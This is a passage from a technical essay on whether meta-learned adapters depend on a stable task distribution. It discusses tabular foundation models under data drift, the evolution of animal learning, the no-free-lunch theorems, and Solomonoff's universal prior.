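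| Datasets | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.754 | 0.665 |
| Real | 0.736 | 0.712 |

The gain on the real data is much smaller, and it nearly vanishes when measured instead by *ROC AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ROC AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.844 on the artificial data but only from 0.820 to 0.822 on the real data, partly because the artificial datasets drift more. Helli and colleagues also say that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate, and they don't claim that their second causal model describes how most real processes change.

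On real data, the drift-trained version scored slightly lower than the ordinary TabPFN on rows from the same periods as the labelled ones (0.814 versus 0.822), although a difference this small may be chance.

### Tabular models since 2025

Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, separated the effect of training on changing worlds from the effect of a better model. They used nine data streams, five real and four artificial, in which rows arrive in order and a model must predict each row's label before learning it. TabPFN and its relatives, known as tabular foundation models, adapted by keeping a limited number of labelled rows in their input, whereas most of the conventional learners in the comparison updated their parameters. With the most recent rows as input, drift training raised mean accuracy from 0.805 for the original TabPFN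 to 0.838 for a version with the same size and architecture.

Newer models without drift training did better still. TabICL v2 reached 0.860 and Google's TabFM 0.869, again using the most recent rows. Much of their performance depended on how recent those rows were. On a stream of smart-meter data, TabICL's accuracy was 0.906 when its input was updated after every row and 0.710 when it was updated every 1,000 rows.

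The rule of keeping the newest rows is itself a stability assumption, because it assumes that the next row will resemble the last few hundred. This worked well on these streams. But it means that the newer models relied on the old assumption that the future will resemble the past, over a span short enough for it to hold, rather than on what meta-training had taught them about change.

The results count somewhat against Gigerenzer's view that complex models lose their advantage when conditions change. The simplest rule in the comparison, which always repeats the last label, had a mean accuracy of 0.413. But this rule is a weak baseline when there are many possible labels, and on a stream of electricity data it beat some of the specialised learners, though not TabICL or TabFM.

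A system can save time by making a more specific assumption about change, such as that a process will return to earlier states. When it does, the system can restore the old rows instead of learning the state again from new labels. Wu, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, built a system that cuts a stream into segments and stores a set of rows for each recurring state. It had the highest mean accuracy of the policies they compared on real streams. In their analysis, the benefit of recall is essentially the accuracy a system would otherwise lose while relearning. Stored rows don't help when a state is new.

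Broader comparisons on data from later periods are harder to interpret. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models with eight conventional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models trailed the best tuned conventional models on datasets where the test rows came later than the training rows, but most of this gap was due to size. Of these datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the analysis allowed for size, the order in time made no significant difference. Predicting for a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital or country, did make a difference. All of these comparisons are relative, so a foundation model can match conventional models on later data even if all of them have become less accurate.

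Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes an attempt to close that gap. The company added synthetic training tables in which the rows to predict come from a different group than the labelled rows. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, the new model matched the best competitors on both unseen groups and later periods. Prior Labs also changed the architecture and doubled the model's width, so this result can't be attributed to the wider training distribution alone. Still, the method is what one would expect from the relocation argument, because the designers identified a kind of change that the training tasks lacked and added it.

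A remedy of this kind helps only with the change it represents. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets with other kinds of shift, such as a change in where the data came from. Every shift that had been harmful was still harmful, and the drift-trained model did measurably worse on three collections of images. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces another set of tabular models, states that such a model works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those it was trained on.

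### When evolution favours learning

Biologists have studied a similar question in animals. In *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that evolution favours learning when conditions differ between generations but stay predictable within a lifetime. He was challenging the common idea that a changeable environment is enough to favour learning. If nothing changes from one generation to the next, an inherited preference works just as well and spares the animal the effort of learning. If conditions change so fast that today's experience doesn't help predict tomorrow's conditions, learning is useless.

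Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). In replicate populations over 30 generations, they varied how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the better of two options and how predictable the better option was across generations. A fly that learns chooses correctly with probability *r*, the chance that its experience points to the better option. A fly that inherits a preference for the option that has usually been better chooses correctly with probability *f*, the chance that this option is better again. If learning does not itself reduce fitness, it should spread when *r* is greater than *f*. In the experiment, some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, which supported the idea that change has these two components.

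Here natural selection is the slow learner and the individual fly is the fast one. The better option can change every generation without harming a fly that learns, but experience has to stay reliable. If experience suddenly became misleading, flies from a population selected for learning would probably do worse than flies that ignored experience.

Selection can also determine *what* animals learn easily. In another experiment, described in *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of flies. The descendants' learning abilities depended on how reliable these associations had been in their population's past. In machine-learning terms, the flies inherited an inductive bias from their ancestors' task distribution.

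### Does a richer description make every process stable?

Another objection is that the dispute is pointless because any process becomes stationary when described in enough detail, which makes the assumption of a stable task distribution empty. For example, a coin's odds drift as it wears down with use, but if the description includes the coin's age, the rule connecting age to bias never changes.

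A fixed rule doesn't by itself make the process stationary, because the coin's age still depends on when one looks. Stationarity also requires something like a mint that keeps replacing worn coins, so that a coin picked at random is as likely to be old today as in ten years. For a history that happens only once, the objector can go further and call all of it a single draw from a distribution over possible histories, and no evidence could show that this distribution had changed.

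The objector is right that some law always stays fixed, but that doesn't help an adapter, which needs its training histories to resemble the ones it will meet later. Suppose a mint changes its machinery on day 10,000 and makes a different kind of coin from then on. A law that mentions the date covers both periods and never changes, yet a network trained only on coins from the first 9,999 days has learned nothing about the new ones. The assumption that training histories resemble future ones can be false, and it was false when Genewein and colleagues changed the pattern of switches. One could describe their training and test sequences as two parts of one larger distribution, but the networks had trained on only one part.

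Adding conditions to the description helps when they recur in the training data, as winters did for Google Flu Trends. If its engineers had added "pandemic" to the list of possible conditions, they would have known to worry about pandemics, but the system could not have learned from any because its training data contained none.

### A ladder with no top

If an adapter needs a stable pattern of change, one can train it on changing patterns instead, but it then needs stability in how those patterns change, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a similar series of levels in *Choice and Chance* (1966) when discussing how to justify induction, the practice of expecting observed regularities to continue.

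The first level of Skyrms's ladder consists of inductive arguments about ordinary things. The second-level argument for trusting them is that they have usually worked in the past, so they will probably work next time. This argument is also inductive, but it is about arguments rather than things, and a third-level argument can defend it in the same way. No argument relies on the rule it defends, so the reasoning isn't circular in the obvious sense.

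But a perverse reasoner, who expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far, can build an equally consistent ladder of justifications. This person's predictions have nearly always failed, but by the perverse second-level rule, what has failed in the past will succeed next time, so the failures count in the method's favour. Since the ladder supports both ways of reasoning, it can't show which is right.

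Meta-training has the form of a second-level argument. An adapter has done well on many past tasks, so its users infer that it will do well on the next. Trying to justify this inference without assuming anything about the future leads to a vicious regress, because each new level needs the same kind of support as the one before.

If the goal is only good prediction, the regress adds little loss. A single task distribution can include every level of change by giving a weight of 1/2 to constant worlds, 1/4 to worlds with a fixed pattern of change, 1/8 to worlds whose pattern changes, and so on, since the weights add up to 1. If the true world is on level *k*, counting constant worlds as level 1, the ideal Bayesian predictor for this distribution loses at most *k* bits more than the ideal predictor for that level alone. The combined distribution still has limited support, however, and avoiding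 that limit would require methods that aim to cover every computable pattern or to do without a task distribution.

The more practical limit is the amount of evidence. Suppose a record of 100,000 tosses contains a switch every 100 tosses and a change of pattern every 50 switches. That gives 1,000 switches from which to learn how the bias changes, but only 20 changes of pattern, and almost no evidence about whether those changes follow a stable rule themselves. At each higher level, a longer stretch of data provides only one example. Beyond some level, the record has too few examples to correct the designer's guess, and an adapter's performance there depends on whether the guess was right. Helli and colleagues had to make such a guess when they invented a causal model of drift, and the difference between their results on artificial and real data gives some idea of how much it can matter.

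## What the no-free-lunch theorems show about meta-learning

The no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that no learning method can beat all others on every possible problem. They hold for any algorithm, including ones nobody has invented yet. They therefore support the weak reading of the relocation argument, that a meta-learned adapter still assumes something about its tasks, without relying on Skyrms's ladder. But they have little to do with stability, and the version that would support the strong reading depends on an assumption that is hard to defend.

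### Two theorems about learning a single task

The original theorem, which David Wolpert reviews in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), concerns *supervised learning*. The learner sees a number of inputs with their labels and then has to predict the labels of other inputs. The theorem has five conditions:

- There are finitely many possible inputs and labels.
- One unknown rule, the *target*, produces the labels in both the training examples and the test.
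- Only inputs that did not appear in the training examples count towards the error.
- The measure of error has a certain symmetry, as a simple count of mistakes does.
- The average gives every possible target the same weight.

Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error. With two labels, that error is one half, so no algorithm does better than random guessing.

The proof needs little mathematics. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, the label of an unseen input is a fair coin toss, independent of all the labels in the training examples. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) also gives a version for partly random labels, in which each input has its own probability of getting a particular label, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner can estimate this probability for inputs it has seen many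 times, but those estimates don't help it predict the label of a new input.

In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a theorem about individual problems rather than an average over problems. For any algorithm that predicts one of two labels, and any number of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves without mistakes but on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. This error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training examples. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so in that case the theorem covers training sets of up to about 550 billion examples.

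Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a short proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. The proof uses a set of equally likely inputs twice as large as the training set. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and the algorithm gets half of these wrong on average over all possible labellings, so its average error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average. Because the error cannot exceed 1, an average of 1/4 requires an error of 1/8 or more at least one time in seven. Hirata (2025) has since formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

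This theorem assumes nothing about which problems are likely, so it doesn't show how often a bad problem will turn up.

### An adapter is also a learning algorithm

In both theorems, a learning algorithm is any procedure that turns data into predictions. Meta-training followed by adaptation is such a procedure. It takes the labels from all the earlier tasks and the first few labels from the new task, and predicts the new task's remaining labels.

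Meta-learning fits Wolpert's setting if we treat each combination of a task and an input as a single input. For example, the same symptoms at hospital 3 and at hospital 7 become two different inputs. The labeled patients from earlier hospitals and the first few from the new hospital are the training examples, and the new hospital's other patients are the unseen inputs. Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on what the inputs are, so the expected error is still one half.

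The theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David applies even more directly. Once meta-training ends, the weights no longer change, and the adapter is an ordinary learner that receives examples of a new task. So if an adapter predicts one of two labels and sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which another learner would make no errors but the adapter has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. Training on more tasks may change which task this is, but there will always be one.

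The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't conflict with Baxter's theorem. It shows only that bad tasks exist, while Baxter's theorem limits how common they are under the distribution that supplied the training tasks. The bad task may be one that this distribution almost never produces.

### Two people and three drinks

A small example makes the averages easy to check. Suppose a task is one person's yes-or-no answers to whether they like tea, coffee and juice. The learner knows all three of Ann's answers, knows Ben's answers for tea and coffee, and has to predict whether Ben likes juice. Each person has 8 possible sets of answers, so there are 64 possible pairs of tasks.

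The learner sees five answers, which can come out in 32 ways. Each of these fits exactly two pairs, one in which Ben likes juice and one in which he doesn't. Whatever rule the learner follows, its prediction is right for one of the two and wrong for the other, so it is right for exactly 32 of the 64 pairs. The table shows this for the rule of copying Ann's answer.

| How Ben's answers compare with Ann's | Pairs of tasks | Pairs for which copying is right |
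|---|---|---|
| All three are the same | 8 | 8 |
| Tea and coffee are the same, juice is different | 8 | 0 |
| Tea, coffee or both are different | 48 | 24 |

Now suppose two people share all their tastes with probability 0.9, and otherwise their answers are independent, with every set of answers equally likely. Ben's answers for tea and coffee then match Ann's with probability 0.9 + 0.1 · 1/4 = 0.925. All three answers match with probability 0.9 + 0.1 · 1/8 = 0.9125. If the learner sees that the answers for tea and coffee match, copying is right with probability 0.9125/0.925, or about 98.6%. If they don't match, the tastes must be independent, and copying is right half the time. Overall, copying is right 95% of the time.

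But if everyone agreed with Ann about tea and coffee and disagreed with her about juice, copying her answer about juice would always be wrong. That world is still orderly, and a learner that expected the disagreement would never make a mistake in it. The same learner would always be wrong about juice in a world where everyone agreed with Ann about everything.

The assumption of 90% shared tastes gives the eight pairs on which copying fails a combined probability of 1.25%, so they were always within the support. After two matches, an ideal Bayesian predictor with that assumption would give the correct answer a probability of 1/74, which is a log loss of about 6.2 bits. That would be a small total for a task with 1,000 tosses, but here there is only one answer to predict, so the predictor has no chance to recover. As with coins that last for only ten tosses, the old frequencies also have to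 be roughly right.

Wolpert's general formula does the same calculation for any problem. It multiplies the probability of each target by how well the algorithm does on that target, then adds up the results. Wolpert describes the sum as a measure of how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the world. Copying is right for the same 32 pairs in every world, but it scores 95% in one and 0% in another because the probabilities of those pairs differ.

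### Learning the distribution from past problems

The probabilities can be estimated from past cases instead of guessed, but Wolpert's argument implies that the theorem still applies. If 900 out of 1,000 earlier pairs of people had the same tastes, that is good evidence for a figure of about 0.9. Wolpert considers the general case of a machine-learning system that uses results from past problems to work out which algorithm suits the real world, and argues that the theorem covers this system because it is itself a learning algorithm.

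In one of Wolpert's examples, Professors Smith and Jones each choose an algorithm for every problem they receive, and Smith's choice has usually done better. One forecaster predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another predicts that Jones will overtake him. Averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, the two forecasters do equally well, even if Jones has been picking solutions at random. Under the same weighting, an adapter's excellent record on past tasks is no evidence that it will do well on new ones.

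Wolpert also proved a theorem that averages over probability distributions instead of individual targets. A distribution over the 64 pairs of tastes is a list of 64 probabilities that add up to 1. Averaged over all such lists, each pair has a probability of 1/64, by symmetry, so the original theorem applies again. An adapter that beats a rival under some task distributions must therefore do correspondingly worse under the others. Wolpert's proof concerns *search*, where an algorithm looks for the best of many options, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert has similar results for learning.

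Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, ask when meta-learning can "defeat" the theorem. Their system recommends an algorithm for each new task. They assume that all tasks are independent draws from one distribution and that the system knows this distribution perfectly, as it would after a very large number of training tasks. The assumption that all tasks share one distribution is the third step of the relocation argument. This case is reasonable to study, but the system escapes the theorem because of what Liu and Guyon assume about future tasks, not because it has seen so many past ones.

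Wolpert makes the same argument about *cross-validation*, the standard way of choosing between algorithms. A scientist trains several algorithms on part of the data, tests them on the rest and keeps the one with the lowest error. A second scientist uses *anti-cross-validation*, which keeps the one with the highest error. The theorem implies that the second scientist does just as well on average over all targets. Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation and accepts that practically everyone prefers cross-validation, but complains that nobody has stated precisely what assumption about the world would justify the preference.

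Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that ordinary learning theory already justifies cross-validation. If a scientist trains *m* algorithms on half of *n* independent examples and chooses the one with the lowest error on the other half, its expected error is at most √(ln *m*/*n*) above that of the best. For 1,000 algorithms and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.026. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm with the highest error on the second half, ends up similarly close to the worst. The two results are compatible because, if every labelling is equally likely, all the candidates have an error near one half, so the best and the worst are almost the same.

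Essentially the same calculation works for choosing between adapters by their errors on held-out tasks. But it requires those tasks and later ones to be independent draws from one distribution, as cross-validation requires of examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this requirement and say that one can relax it to stationarity "but not much beyond".

### Related tasks that do not help

In Wolpert's average, almost all tasks are unrelated to each other. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove a theorem for tasks that have much in common. A learner has *N* datasets of *n* examples each and is evaluated on one particular task. The labels take two values, and the same classifier (a rule that assigns a label to each input) is best for every task. If the learner were given information on how informative each dataset was, it could combine them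 so that its error fell as *N* grew.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee this from the data alone. Without further restrictions, the best rate such an algorithm can guarantee is *n* to the power −1/(2 − β), no matter how many tasks there are, which is roughly what it could achieve with a single dataset. The number β, between 0 and 1, describes how noisy the labels are. The rate goes from 1/√*n* at β = 0, where there is no limit on the noise, towards 1/*n* as β approaches 1 and the labels become cleaner. The theorem applies only if β is below 1.

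The proof in Hanneke and Xu's *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) combines a few good datasets with many noisy ones. The good datasets contain only the one input whose label is in doubt, always with the correct label. The noisy datasets rarely contain that input, and when they do, its label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With enough noisy datasets, some will by chance contain only that input, with the wrong label every time. These look exactly as good datasets would if the opposite label were correct, so the learner can't tell which datasets to trust.

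This takes an enormous number of tasks. The original proof requires *n* to be less than 2/β − 1, so at β = 0.5 it covers at most two examples per task. Under the conditions Hanneke and Xu list, it then needs about 6 million noisy datasets with one example each, or about 10²⁷ with two each. Hanneke and Xu prove a stronger version that works for any number of examples per task, but the number of tasks must still grow exponentially with the number of examples per task. These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that combining a few thousand real datasets is likely to fail.

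There are also exceptions. When β is 1, a learner can pool all the data and do almost as well as possible. If some fixed fraction of the tasks are close enough to the target task, an algorithm can succeed without being told which they are. At any noise level, ranking the tasks by how close they are to the target is enough to combine them nearly optimally. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggest that such rankings may be available when conditions drift slowly. Keeping only the newest rows, which worked well for tabular models on data streams, amounts to ranking the data by age.

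In Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem, the learner fails because it doesn't know which of its past tasks are informative. Change isn't the cause, since every dataset comes from its own fixed distribution and the best classifier is the same for all of them. Baxter's theory avoids this difficulty by guaranteeing good performance only on average.

### A stable world can be impossible to learn

The target doesn't change in Wolpert's theorem either, since the same target labels both the training and test examples. The learner still does no better than chance, because past examples may give no information about a target even when it is fixed.

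The coins show this more simply. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, it is as if the mint made only fair coins. Tosses of a fair coin are independent and stationary, so this world is about as stable as a world can be, yet no learner can expect to predict more than half of them correctly. The broad mint instead makes every *bias* equally likely, so the first toss carries information about the second.

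A changing world can be easy to learn. If a target reversed all its labels every midnight, a learner designed for this would make no more mistakes than with a constant target. Wolpert's theorem shows that learning requires an inductive bias that suits the problem. Stability isn't enough to ensure this, and it isn't always necessary.

If each input includes the date, a single fixed target can describe a changing world, just as pooling the hospitals made them one problem. The theorem then covers change too, but it weights every possible history equally, whether or not anything changes, so it still gives stability no special role.

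*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) removes the fixed target. A learner predicts each digit of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. The sequence may keep to one pattern for a million digits and then switch to another, or have no pattern at all. Belot doesn't assign probabilities to the sequences, so there is no choice of average to object to.

If success means making no more mistakes after some point, any method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. After a method's last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it succeeds on is therefore determined by a finite opening, and there are only countably many finite openings.

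Belot also considers an easier standard, under which a method may keep making mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Each method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a *meagre* set in the topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, as many as they like each time. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. Here, the second player can do so by repeatedly adding long runs of digits that the method gets wrong. Belot proves similar results for learners that give probabilities instead of definite predictions.

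A meagre set can still have probability one, though. For any coin from the broad mint, the share of heads approaches the coin's bias with probability one, and so do the predictions of Laplace's rule. Yet the sequences in which the share of heads approaches a limit form a meagre set. Unlike Wolpert's result, which assumes a fixed target, Belot's theorems apply to unstable worlds, but they give no reason to expect a method to fail in the world where it is used.

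They also contradict the idea that all methods are equally good. In some of Belot's settings, for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so some methods are strictly better than others even though none is best.

### Is it neutral to treat all problems as equally likely?

Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost replied directly to Wolpert in 2005. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote them as saying that machine learning relies on the *weak assumption* that the process supplying our learning problems doesn't make them all equally likely. A *strong assumption* adds that we know the actual distribution, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation. Provost later spoke about the theorem at a workshop on meta-learning. *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about the talk, calls the theorem "the most complicated way we know of to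 say that a bias is required".

The weak assumption is surely true, but it doesn't help much. It holds both in the world where 90% of people share Ann's tastes, so that copying is an excellent rule, and in the world where everyone disagrees with her about juice, so that copying is useless. Wolpert makes the same point, that uneven probabilities alone give no reason to prefer any particular algorithm.

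The strong assumption would be enough, and meta-training can be seen as an attempt to satisfy it, since the adapter's weights implicitly encode which tasks have been common. But past tasks indicate the distribution of future tasks only if the process that supplies them stays much the same. A defender of meta-learning who answers Wolpert this way has therefore accepted much of the argument that meta-learning only moves the stable-world assumption to the task distribution.

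Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to Wolpert's starting point instead. They ask why the burden of proof should fall on anyone who doubts that all targets are equally likely, when Wolpert has not justified weighting them equally. Equal weights imply a definite belief, though they may look like a neutral expression of ignorance. Suppose a learner has to label 1,000 unseen inputs. If all labellings are equally likely, the probability that it gets even 60% of them right is less than one in a billion, whatever it has seen before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, which makes it unsurprising that all methods are equally good under them. The philosopher Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, likewise objects that the theorem relies on a distribution unfavourable to induction.

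By 2020, Wolpert presents the equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms and explicitly not as a description of the real world, which is a more modest position than this criticism might suggest. Read this way, the theorem is a good reason to state one's assumptions, but it no longer supports the claim that all algorithms are equally good.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning problems in general. Gigerenzer raises much the same doubt about large worlds. The doubt applies to meta-learning theory as well as to Wolpert's argument. A mint, or a program that generates synthetic tables, has a real task distribution that anyone can inspect. It is much less clear what would count as *the* distribution of next year's medical or economic problems.

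### Justification relative to a model

Even without the equal weights, the theorem implies that every algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another would succeed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but argue that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone. These algorithms also take as input a *model*, meaning a set of possible explanations or rules that the user considers suitable for the problem. A Bayesian method, for example, has no output until someone supplies a prior.

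It then makes sense to ask how well such a method does relative to its model. We can use learning theory to answer this, and the answers favour the usual methods over their perverse opposites. A user who has good reason to trust the model also has good reason to trust the result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a *model-relative* justification.

The ideal Bayesian predictor has a justification of this kind, with its task distribution as the model. Its total excess loss is at most log(1/*w*) on any task with weight *w* in that distribution. TabPFN's developers chose their model when they wrote the program that generates the training tables, so users can ask whether real tables resemble the generated ones. This comparison is harder for users of a large language model, because nobody has written down the distribution that its training data represent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that deep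 learning in general doesn't separate the model neatly from the method.

A model-relative justification leaves open why anyone should trust the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect that attempts to answer this will soon lead back to assumptions that did not come from machine learning, and then to the general problem of induction. Meta-learning adds a step, because the adapter's inductive bias is itself learned from earlier tasks. Defending that bias requires defending the choice of those tasks and the belief that they resemble future tasks.

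### Which reading supports the relocation argument

The no-free-lunch theorems support the strong reading of the relocation argument only if all possible problems are given equal weight. All learning algorithms would then be equally good on average, so meta-learning would be no better than ordinary learning in any world, stable or unstable. But the same assumption would also undermine the stable-world principle, because Gigerenzer's simple rules are algorithms too and would lose any advantage over complex models.

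The more modest interpretation, that no algorithm succeeds on every learnable problem, supports the weak reading. Every adapter has an inductive bias, so it will do badly on some tasks that another learner would do well on, and meta-training can't change this. But the theorem doesn't establish that the adapter needs *stability*. Inferring that it does would be similar to a mistake the philosopher Elliott Sober found in David Hume's argument about induction, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature.

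Meta-learning depends on stability because adapters get their bias from past tasks, and that bias will usually suit new tasks only if they resemble the old ones in the relevant respects. Designers can weaken this dependence by adding invented tasks, as Prior Labs did, but the adapter then relies more on how well they have guessed what future tasks might be like.

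## Universal priors and worst-case guarantees

An adapter needs a bias from somewhere, but its designer can try to choose one that requires as few assumptions as possible. One well-developed approach, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives some weight to every process that a computer could carry out. The other, *prediction with expert advice*, uses no task distribution. Both lead to guarantees that hold even if the world changes without warning, so they are the hardest cases for the relocation argument.

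### Solomonoff's mixture

Imagine a mint that makes computer programs instead of coins. It writes them by tossing a fair coin for each bit, then runs them on a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), because each of its bits has to match a toss. The probability that the mint's output begins with the sequence x is therefore

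M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

This is Solomonoff's mixture, which predicts the next digit as any mixture does. It gives short programs more weight than long ones, which is a version of Occam's razor.

If a program of ℓ bits generates the data, that program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the sum, so the total log loss, −log₂ M(x), is at most ℓ bits. This is the log(1/w) rule with w = 2^(−ℓ). If one always bets on the digit with the higher probability under M, each wrong bet means that the actual digit had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss. There can therefore be at most ℓ wrong bets, even in an endless sequence. This is compatible with Belot's theorem that every method fails on uncountably many sequences, since there are only countably many programs.

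Solomonoff's mixture includes random processes because a program can use further coin tosses while it runs. If a program of K bits turns fair coin tosses into samples from some process, the mixture loses at most K bits more than someone who knows the process. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives Solomonoff's result in terms of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, whose expected sum over an infinite sequence is at most K · ln 2.

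### Why changing worlds are included

The proof does not require the process to be stationary. For example, a program can print 734,519 zeros and then print ones forever. It needs about 20 more bits than a program that prints only zeros to specify where the change occurs, and a few more for the new rule. Solomonoff's mixture therefore loses some tens of bits at the change, however sudden, and then predicts the ones.

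The mixture still favors stability. A change at any particular digit near the 700,000th has roughly a millionth of the weight of no change, so until the evidence points to a change, the mixture predicts that the current pattern will continue. The weight is lower because describing a change makes a program longer, not because anyone assumed that changes are rare.

If changes never stop and follow no rule, no finite program generates the whole sequence. The loss at any point is still at most the length of the shortest program that prints the digits so far. If a new rule arrives every 1,000 digits and takes 40 bits to describe, including when it starts, the loss grows without limit, but only by about 0.04 bits per digit.

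One can also put a prior over the universal machines themselves and update it from one sequence to the next, which resembles adding a level to Skyrms's ladder. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that the result is just another Solomonoff mixture, so for computable processes the ladder has a top level. Young's version also avoids repeating the full error of learning from scratch on every new task, and its average excess error falls to zero as the number of sequences grows. But that excess is measured against a predictor that knows the single distribution behind all the sequences, so this benefit again requires a stable task distribution.

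The remaining assumption is that the data come from a computation, perhaps with random input. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, calls this assumption very broad and argues that it is enough to avoid the no-free-lunch theorem. The assumption is not neutral. Of all sequences of 1,000 digits, fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence, so under Wolpert's equal weights, Solomonoff's mixture can't do much better than guessing in almost every world.

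This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can list all the possible states of a large world, because the list of programs is complete without anyone having to foresee what is on it. Even an uncomputable world can't produce a finite record that the mixture rules out, since every finite record is the output of some program. But if the only such program is one that contains the record word for word, it is as long as the record itself.

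### The price of covering everything

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually print the data. No general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will.

Faster hardware won't help, because any predictor that runs on a computer has a computable binary sequence that it can never learn. Each digit in the sequence is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit on every digit, and tossing a coin would do at least as well. The program for this sequence is the predictor's code with a few lines added. For a neural network, that code includes billions of bits of weights, so the sequence is unlikely to arise by accident, but an opponent with a copy of the network could produce it easily.

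The length of a program also depends on the machine it is written for. Changing to another universal machine adds at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, which hardly matters over a billion digits but can be decisive over short sequences. Young notes that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. In their review of this research, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) also accept that the constant can be large for short sequences and matter in practice.

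A record of whether flu rose or fell in each week from 2003 to 2007 is too short for the bound to help. It has about 260 entries, and a forecaster who tosses a coin loses one bit on each, so any bound above 260 bits is useless. A program that simulated an epidemic, with its seasons, contacts and mutations, would surely be far longer than that. With so little data, the predictions depend mostly on which programs are short on the chosen machine, so choosing the machine amounts to guessing what the world is like.

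### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to meta-train networks to approximate Solomonoff's mixture. They used the same training loop as for coins but replaced the coins with random programs. The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions, and each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

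The network would converge to Solomonoff's mixture if the limits on program length and running time went to infinity, the network could represent the mixture, and training found it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network unrealistic. They also prove that almost any computable way of generating programs can replace fair coin tosses if every finite program keeps a positive probability, because the effect is the same as choosing a different universal machine. This let them use a generator that produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

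They tested five kinds of network in three sizes. Larger networks had lower losses, and all of them had losses below a rough upper limit based on the length of the program behind each sequence. Losses were higher on sequences from longer programs, as the theory predicts. The more important test used 15 algorithmic tasks that did not come from the random programs, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers trained on random programs were slightly more accurate than random guessing on these tasks. This is evidence that random programs contain some reusable patterns, but it falls far short of universal prediction. The transformers also failed on sequences four times as long as those they had trained on.

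Bloem instead made the training data by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights. A transformer trained only on this output predicted text from all six test datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. On some datasets it beat a simple model that predicts the next character by counting which characters have followed the last few, but it did worse than that model on others, including some for which Bloem knew a better solution existed.

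One of Bloem's examples of a transferable pattern is that a character's frequency early in a sequence usually predicts its later frequency fairly well. This is close to an assumption of stationarity. Nobody built it into the network, which could learn it because the output of random computations tends to have this property.

More recent methods choose the programs deliberately. Cowsik and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, train one network to write programs whose output is at the limit of what another network can learn. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs whose output best prepares a network for a particular later use. Targeting a particular use may well be more practical, but it again requires a guess about future tasks.

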